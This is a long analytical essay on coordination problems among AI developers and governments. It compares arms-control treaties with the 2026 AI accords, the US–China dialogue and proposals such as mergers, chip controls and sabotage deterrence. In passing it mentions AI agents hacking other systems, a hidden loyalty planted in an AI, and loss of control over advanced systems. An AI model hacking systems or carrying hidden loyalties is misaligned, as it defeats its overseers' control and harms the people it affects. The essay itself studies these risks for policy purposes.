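An agreement does not always need everyone. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how small a group could gain from restraint even if everyone else carried on as before. Suppose there are ten parties, and each one that holds back loses 3 but brings a benefit of 1 to all ten, including itself. If four hold back together, each gains 4 and loses 3, so they are better off than if nobody held back. If one left, the other three would only break even and would have no reason to continue. Each member therefore has a reason to stay, and the same would be true with fifty parties.

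At the end of 2025, the three largest of the five leading American AI developers used about 74 per cent of the group's computing power. A pact among those three would involve three pairs of companies instead of ten, but the companies outside it would carry on. If they were six months behind, like the follower in Gan's diffusion model, the pact might gain about a year, or more if its members slowed down instead of stopping.

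A supplier that all the parties depend on can do much of the checking they would otherwise do on each other. Ten developers form 45 pairs, but a chip maker or cloud company that serves all ten has only ten customers to watch. It can also punish a party that cheats by cutting off its deliveries or access, without harming the others. Such a supplier would remove much of the difficulty that Oye described.

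But the supplier has to be willing to lose a customer, or a government has to force the supplier to act. A developer that already has enough chips for its next training run could also ignore the threat for a while. The method works better on American developers that rent their computing power than on Chinese ones, which also have Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

*Nested agreements* divide a large group into smaller ones. If the five American and six Chinese developers each made a pact among themselves and the two governments made one with each other, the number of pairs would fall from 55 to 26. If each government checked its own companies, instead of the companies checking each other, only 12 relationships would remain. The agreement would then depend on both governments being able to control their companies and willing to report honestly on them. Oye also recommended dividing large negotiations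 into bilateral or regional ones, though this may leave outsiders worse off.

### If losing control harms the winner too

The arguments so far mostly assume that a party gains by cheating if the others keep their word, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, disputed this in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the riches may break the ice under everybody, including themselves.

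Suppose that a party that builds powerful AI alone gains W if it keeps control, and that everyone, including the builder, loses D if it does not. If the chance of losing control is p, building alone beats holding back only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, or

p < W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. Above that, a party that expects the others to hold back does best to hold back too, so the agreement can survive without punishment.

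This condition does not depend on the number of parties. A party that builds alone takes the same gamble whether it has one rival or nine, so the temptation to break a pact that everyone else is keeping does not grow with the group. With the shared prize, by contrast, each new party made cheating relatively more attractive.

Extra parties still make trust harder. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe system is worth −1, a disaster is worth −9, and p is 20 per cent. Suppose also that the contenders are equally matched and that only the first system can cause a disaster. A party that expects a rival to race anyway does better to join in, because its restraint would not prevent the danger. With two parties, holding back is therefore a party's best choice only if it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to hold back. The likelihood required of each other party rises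 to 65 per cent with three parties, 80 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten. In every case the chance that all the others hold back must be a little over 40 per cent, and a larger group reaches that level only if each member is more likely to hold back.

If any racer's system could cause a disaster, not just the winner's, extra racers would make joining less attractive. With the same payoffs, the risk from each system must be below 11 per cent for a party to gain by racing against one rival, and below about 5 per cent for it to gain by joining four. Joining the larger race adds the same danger for a smaller chance of the prize. A party that believed the risk was above the threshold would stay out even without an agreement.

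All of this depends on what the decision-makers believe. The survey estimates of 5 to 10 per cent that Gan cites are at or below the limit in the example, so reasonable leaders could disagree about which game they are playing, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. If each leader independently has a 20 per cent chance of thinking the risk low enough to build alone, the chance that none of them thinks so is 64 per cent with two leaders and 33 per cent with five.

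## Agreements with two, several and many parties, from arms treaties to AI

Governments have limited dangerous weapons through treaties with as few as two parties and as many as 191. Two-party treaties did the most to restrain existing arsenals, while treaties with many parties mainly kept states from acquiring weapons they lacked. Non-parties caused trouble for both kinds. The AI agreements of 2026 require much less of their parties than any of these treaties did, and each leaves out important contenders.

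| Treaty | Who had to agree | What it limited | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Germany, Soviet Russia |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | France, China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The same three and any 40 others | The spread of nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan, Israel; France and China until 1992 |
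| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Long-range missile launchers; missile defences | Britain, France, China |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | All other missile powers, including China |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | All nuclear explosions | Nine of the 44, as of the end of 2025 |
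| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Deployed long-range warheads, 1,550 each | The other seven nuclear states |

### Two parties

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. One froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers for five years at about 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet, and capped submarine missile launchers at 710 American and 950 Soviet. The United States accepted lower numbers because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement limited neither bombers nor warheads per missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads to their existing launchers.

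The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty was meant to stop a cycle in which each side answered the other's defences by building more missiles. The two countries could check compliance with both agreements by satellite, since missile silos and submarine yards are visible from orbit, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

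Third countries complicated these agreements from the start. Soviet negotiators declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines than they already had or were building, the Soviet Union could add the same number. The United States rejected this claim. The ABM Treaty also barred the United States from building a nationwide defence against Chinese missiles, like the one it had announced in 1967. When President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, he said the country had to be able to defend itself against terrorists and "rogue states".

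The INF Treaty of 1987, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, went further by abolishing a whole class of weapons. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each country's inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in the other country. Soviet negotiators had long wanted to count British and French missiles too, and the treaty became possible partly because they dropped this demand. The United States left in 2019, mainly over an accusation that Russia had deployed a banned missile. American officials also complained that China was free to build missiles that the treaty forbade the United States to have. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party.

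New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that real arms control now had to include China.

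### How a third arsenal upsets a two-party limit

China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the American Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than the United States or Russia has, which is why China has refused to join their arms talks. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to the Chinese level.

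Counting China's weapons makes it harder for the United States and Russia to agree on warhead limits. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no pair of limits satisfies both unless China has none. For example, if Russia has 1,550 warheads and China has 1,000, the United States asks for 2,550. Russia then asks for 2,550 as well, so the United States asks for 3,550, and each further round adds another 1,000.

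The two countries don't have to make these demands. A government that only wants enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate doesn't need to match the combined total of its rivals, and it could accept equal limits with Russia while China's arsenal grew. But the surviving weapons would then have to deter two countries at once, and American planners disagree about how many that takes. A treaty between two powers is easiest when both can ignore everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union nearly could in 1972.

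### Agreements among a few

The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the closest historical match for an agreement among the leading AI companies. Its five parties had very unequal fleets, and it limited battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Those limits gave an effective number of contenders of 4.1, close to the 4.5 for the five American AI developers when measured by computing power. The treaty also paused the building of new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and the parties scrapped many existing ships.

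This was possible because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors, and because all five governments wanted to save money after the First World War. American code-breakers were also reading Japanese telegrams, so although Japan publicly asked for 70 per cent of American tonnage, the United States knew that the Japanese government would accept 60 per cent.

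Competition moved to ships whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and the navies were soon building many of about that size. France and Italy refused to take part in a 1927 conference on cruisers, which failed. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits in London in 1930, but France and Italy did not accept them. Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty in 1936. A limit on AI training runs might also shift competition elsewhere, for instance towards methods that improve a model after training.

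The partial test ban of 1963 began as an attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The negotiators could not agree on inspections, which they needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The three powers therefore banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. This settled the dispute over verification but let the competition continue, and most of the nuclear tests of the Cold War took place underground after the treaty.

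France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and China continued until 1980. The treaty survived without them because its three members gained from their own restraint whatever others did. Giving up atmospheric tests reduced fallout, and the members could still develop weapons through underground tests. A pact to slow AI development would depend more on what outsiders did, since an outsider that kept going would catch up with the members.

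### Technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties by the United Nations' count, which includes North Korea, although it announced its withdrawal in 2003. Five may keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967. The others promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A single agency inspects all the states without nuclear weapons, whereas the parties would form 18,145 pairs if they all had to inspect each other.

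*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether rivals in an AI race could make a similar trade. In its model, a leader and a laggard build up knowledge over many rounds, at a pace that depends partly on luck. Every discovery brings some benefit, but some also have side effects that hurt both sides. Whoever reaches transformative AI first gains a large advantage at the other's expense. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research.

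Paying the laggard money to stop would often fail. Suppose the laggard is 12 months behind and could rejoin the race with some hope of winning while the gap is under 18 months. If it stops in return for monthly payments while the leader carries on, the gap reaches 18 months after half a year, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses. If the leader instead makes a single large payment at the start, the laggard can take the money and continue racing.

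Sharing knowledge avoids both problems. If the leader hands over general findings once they are 12 months old, the laggard stays about 12 months behind. The laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, since the leader has already tested what it shares, and the two sides spend less on duplicate research.

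Whether the leader and a laggard can reach an agreement depends on the size of the gap between them. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are more valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal, but not too close, presumably because a laggard with a good chance of winning would want too much in exchange for giving up.

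Stafford and Trager also find that these bargains can work when neither side can fully observe what the other is doing. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, which makes hiding costly. As historical evidence, they point out that about 40 countries could make nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, but acknowledge that American protection also kept many allies from building them.

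Critics of the nuclear bargain argue that civilian help has spread the means to make weapons. Enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. The problem seems worse for AI, where the same general model can write business software and attack computer networks, so it would be hard to share harmless findings without the dangerous ones. The theoretical model also has only two players. With several laggards, a leader would have to worry about one of them passing on what it learned, and one refusal could bring the others back into the race.

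### When 44 states each have a veto

The comprehensive test ban of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size anywhere, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states helped negotiate it and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia insisted on such a rule so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not stay outside while others gave up testing.

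Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. By the end of 2025, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. If each of the 44 required states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all ratifying would be about 10 per cent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring ratification from only three named states and any 40 others, and it was in force within two years.

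Even so, the test ban has had some effect. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests. From 1999 to 2025 no other country announced a nuclear explosion. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, because the major powers had already stopped testing by 1996 and had data from more than 2,000 earlier explosions. But monitoring can work, and governments can observe a limit, before every party has agreed to it.

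### What the AI companies have promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, posted "Dario is right".

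Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), from the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that promised to admit evaluators, together used about 48 per cent of the five American developers' computing power at the end of 2025. None of the four executives committed his company to a particular speed, and no Chinese developer took part in the exchange.

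The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

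Each company promises four layers of checks on its own work:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

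The reference to hacking evidently responds to the incidents of the preceding months. According to the accord's opening, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so no company takes on a duty to check its rivals. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

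All five leading American developers signed, which covers every American contender by the strict count. No contender outside the United States signed, including the four to six Chinese developers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting without signing, and their companies own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Nvidia signed, but the accord's duties concern companies that train and deploy advanced models, and none calls for Nvidia to use its position as a supplier to check on its customers.

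Trump called the accord "morally binding". Moral pressure works best on people who have personally given their word, but Huang, one of the six, left his position less than two months later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he had resigned by the November summit.

### Does it matter that the accord leaves speed free?

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no penalties and lets each lab choose how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable. Audits do not change the prize for winning or the advantage of arriving earlier. They might still reduce the danger by making labs take more care. But even if every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, five times the share in his main scenario, the chance of disaster with three racing labs would fall only from 75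 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

These percentages come from an assumed scenario, and the argument that audits don't slow a race is stronger than the numbers. But that argument assumes audits have no effect on speed, and an auditor who found serious faults could delay a release. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company corrects such faults, and a company that had to repair its controls several times a year would move more slowly, even without a speed limit. How often this happens will depend on auditors the companies themselves hire.

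Supporters can reply that audits are a first step. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop such standards, and the accord allows that governments might later make its measures law. The history of arms control offers some support for this view. The SALT agreement of 1972 let both arsenals grow, but the two governments learned to count each other's launchers, accepted inspectors on their territory in 1987 and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. Those cuts came 19 years after SALT, however, and AI developers may not have that long.

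A limit on speed would also require each company to know what its rivals have built. Under SALT, each side could see this for itself, but the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, so companies learn nothing about their rivals' unreleased models. The audits therefore don't shorten the disclosure delay that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The companies could fix this fairly easily, for instance by letting auditors tell the other signatories when a model passes an agreed level of ability.

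### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a meeting on the technology's risks and benefits by November and a channel for the governments to contact each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Four days after the announcement, Trump gave American agencies 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", the channel's official subject, which American law did not yet define.

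Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between them. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

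Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline, originally a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Like the AI channel today, the hotline at first had no list of events that required its use. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents added one. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to announce missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

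The channel connects two governments, but about a dozen companies own most of the systems that could cause an incident. Washington can only report incidents it knows about, and the accord commits companies to report problems to their own boards. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network, a warning to Beijing might depend on the company telling Washington. China's government has more control over its companies, but it would still have to learn of an accident before reporting it.

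### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific governments in Shenzhen, China. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describe two different rules. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The broader rule would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the narrower one might not.

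No official text settles which he meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. His call covers more than military use, but the account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

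The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if both governments keep to it, a human decision can become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people. Inspectors would struggle to check whether people are making those decisions, because the same weapon can work with or without a person approving each shot. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, and the other six nuclear states are not part of the understanding.

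The dialogue is taking place while the United States tries to hold back China's AI industry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military use, and that American companies should keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China can still buy Nvidia's older H200 chips under licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few of them.

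This is almost the reverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the leading powers offered nuclear technology and asked for restraint. The United States is offering China advice on testing, withholding the technology China most wants, and has not publicly asked it to limit how capable its models become. If Washington wanted such a limit, chips would be the obvious thing to offer in exchange, but the administration currently treats staying ahead as the goal.

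Neither government seems close to negotiating a limit on development. Trump said in Shenzhen that people must be careful with the technology, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Some pressure is coming from elsewhere. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

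George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that both governments may prefer to begin with easier subjects, such as farm trade, because early results can build trust. The September channel could also build trust if the two countries start to use it for small incidents. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

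## Proposals to reduce the number of contenders, and their costs

Governments and companies have found it hard to agree on a limit, partly because there are so many of them. Some researchers and officials therefore propose reducing the number of contenders by merging developers, keeping new ones out or making it pointless to race alone. Others would keep the present developers but give more governments a say over them.

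| Proposal | Number of contenders afterwards | Problem it targets | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Fewer companies | Haste and safety shortcuts | Economic models |
| A single national project | One per country | Haste, shortcuts, theft | Argument, and the Manhattan Project |
| Limits on chips | Fewer newcomers | Reckless entrants, near-ties | Export controls, one model |
| A careful public project | One more | Shortcuts by private firms | One model |
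| Threats of sabotage | The same | The prize for winning | Nuclear deterrence |
| A cartel of states and firms | The same | Secrecy and cheating | Trade regimes |
| Joint projects and shared ownership | Fewer, or the same | Fear of a rival's victory | Few precedents |

### Merging developers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that consolidation can leave people better off in some circumstances, because firms in a smaller industry put less of their resources into speed. In the simple example of firms dividing a fixed pool of money, going from five firms to three lowers the chance of disaster only from 29 to 25 per cent, while going from two to one lowers it from 20 per cent to zero. In Gan's model, too, going from four labs to three helps a little and going from three to two helps much more. So one merger among the five American developers would probably achieve little. The mergers that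 help most in these models would leave one or two companies in control of the technology.

It also matters which companies merge. If OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the effective number of American developers would fall from 4.5 to 3.0, and the new company would have nearly half of the group's computing power. A merger of Meta and SpaceXAI would lower the number only to 3.9. Polborn (2025) argues in *Competitively Irresponsible* that when developers value the prize differently, only the most reckless one determines whether a given level of restraint can last. By that reasoning, merging two careful companies would not make restraint easier to sustain, but buying the most reckless one would, provided that its managers did not end up running the combined company.

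American law generally forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, so regulators or Congress would have to accept safety as a reason for an exception. Companies could also leave the race voluntarily. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival met these conditions, and it is still competing.

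### A single national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The five American developers together used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around three times the rough estimate for all of China. A project that pooled this computing power could pull well ahead of China.

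*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether merging Western AGI development into a single project would make the race safer. The merger might give the United States a larger lead, which could let it slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. However, China might respond by pooling its own developers or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The American project might also be slower than expected because of bureaucracy and because fewer teams would be trying new ideas. And a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

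The Manhattan Project offers some support for the last worry. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist who left the project.

An American national project might start the race with China that it was meant to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American race could provoke a war or end in a Chinese victory, and that either country could lose control of its systems.

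Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the project would fail on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They might hold back if they did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. They might hold back if they did not know how close the project was to success, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. They might also hold back if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

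Security against spying creates a similar problem, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the project's work have more reason to attack it. Strict security would also probably require concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in one strike. Forethought is less sure how having a single project would affect the risk of theft. One project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more employees and buildings to guard.

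Consolidation could still make it easier for countries to reassure each other, because one project per country would leave fewer rivals to reassure. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders think superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping their control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad, so they build it. If inspections lowered the chance of China building it below 10 per cent, the Americans would do better to wait. With four rivals deciding independently, inspections would have to lower each one's chance below 2.6 per cent.

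The strongest objection is that the project would have too much power at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup more likely to succeed. Forethought argues that a coup is less likely with many developers, because competitors have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and must sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the public access to them too. It would also be easier for someone in a single project to give its AI a hidden loyalty. The project's leaders could ignore formal checks and balances more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

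Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. It calls the question very unclear, but thinks nobody should be confident that centralising is a good idea. Its conclusions rest mostly on arguments about incentives, because no government has ever taken over a private industry of this kind and size.

A government can preserve some rivalry inside a single programme. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, and Livermore later designed the warhead for the first Polaris missiles. This rivalry improved the weapons but did not limit the power of the government that owned them.

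### Controlling chips

Limits on chips keep out newcomers, who might be less careful than the leaders, and can widen the leaders' lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments record where advanced chips go, inspect stockpiles and change the chips' built-in software so that they report their location. The main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments do with uranium. American export controls go further and are meant to slow China's AI development.

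The evidence on export controls is mixed, but they have probably delayed China without excluding it. Chinese developers are still only about half a year behind, partly thanks to smuggled and rented chips. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that any single power can control AI. They argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This seems too strong, since Huawei still makes far less AI computing power than Nvidia. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make them useless.

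Keeping newcomers out is different from cutting the resources of companies already in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about resources implies that such cuts make AGI safer when there are many firms and more dangerous when there are few.

If the real cutoff were between three and four firms, as in the simple example, rationing chips among five companies could help, but rationing them between two could do harm. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. This advice comes entirely from the model, and nobody has measured where the cutoff is for AI.

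### A careful public competitor

According to the same research, adding a contender also has some merit, because a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar model, according to the University of Chicago article.

The simple example gives a less hopeful result. Suppose a public project joins two private firms in the race, has as much money as each of them and spends 5 per cent of it on speed. It wins about 11 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 20 to 19 per cent. If the project has five times as much money as each firm and spends 10 per cent of it on speed, it wins half the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 17 per cent. In both cases the private firms spend slightly more on speed than before, because they are less likely to win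 and so have less to lose. The public project therefore reduces the chance of disaster only by winning. The more hopeful finding probably depends on features that the example leaves out.

If the example is right, a public project has to be a serious contender to make much difference, and Switzerland's is not. An American project could be, but the US government might then press it to win, making it a national project with private rivals.

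### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* would try to stop any contender from winning outright, without changing their number. Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, wrote it with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could secretly spoil a training run, hack a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. Wang, Hendrycks and Schmidt call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the leading AI powers' position. They recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

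The paper rejects a national project, which it describes as a compound in the American desert, partly because of MAIM. Satellites could easily find the compound, and a large fraction of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

Sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, has to happen before the threshold is reached, and companies might approach it in private. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that the outcome depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He also doubts that a state could deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker programme to destroy a stronger one. Covert attacks are even harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

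Past cases suggest that states often hesitate to act against a rival's programme, and that sabotage delays programmes more often than it ends them. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

With more than two states, two opposite mistakes become more likely. One is that nobody acts, because each threatened state would prefer that another take the risk. Suppose the harm a state suffers by carrying out sabotage is a fifth of the benefit it gets if the project is stopped. A single threatened state always acts. If several threatened states each choose at random whether to act, using the probability from the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance that none acts is 4 per cent with two states and 13 per cent with five.

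The other mistake is attacking a harmless project. If each state has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking such a project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two states and 41 per cent with five, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. More states also mean more suspects after a covert attack, and the attacker could try to frame another state.

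Having several private companies makes sabotage less effective. If the leading American developers are only weeks apart, destroying one company's training run sets the country back by weeks. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because of its size and variety, and that making it vulnerable on purpose, to reassure rivals, would be physically and politically difficult. Companies also depend on their governments to retaliate for them. After the security-test incidents of 2026, a government could mistake an accident for sabotage.

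MAIM therefore seems to fit two national projects better than the current field of a dozen companies. A single large project would be easier to sabotage, which is a weakness for its owner but might make the threat of sabotage more believable.

### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between Washington and Beijing would also be too narrow, because other governments and private companies matter too much. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set stricter rules for outsiders than for members.

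The cartel would aim to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Today the same model can plan deliveries or coordinate a drone swarm, so inspectors could not check a limit on military AI without seeing commercial and military secrets. Members might put a hidden digital mark in every military system, run these systems on separate hardware and networks, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Members would audit each other and share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the same rules.

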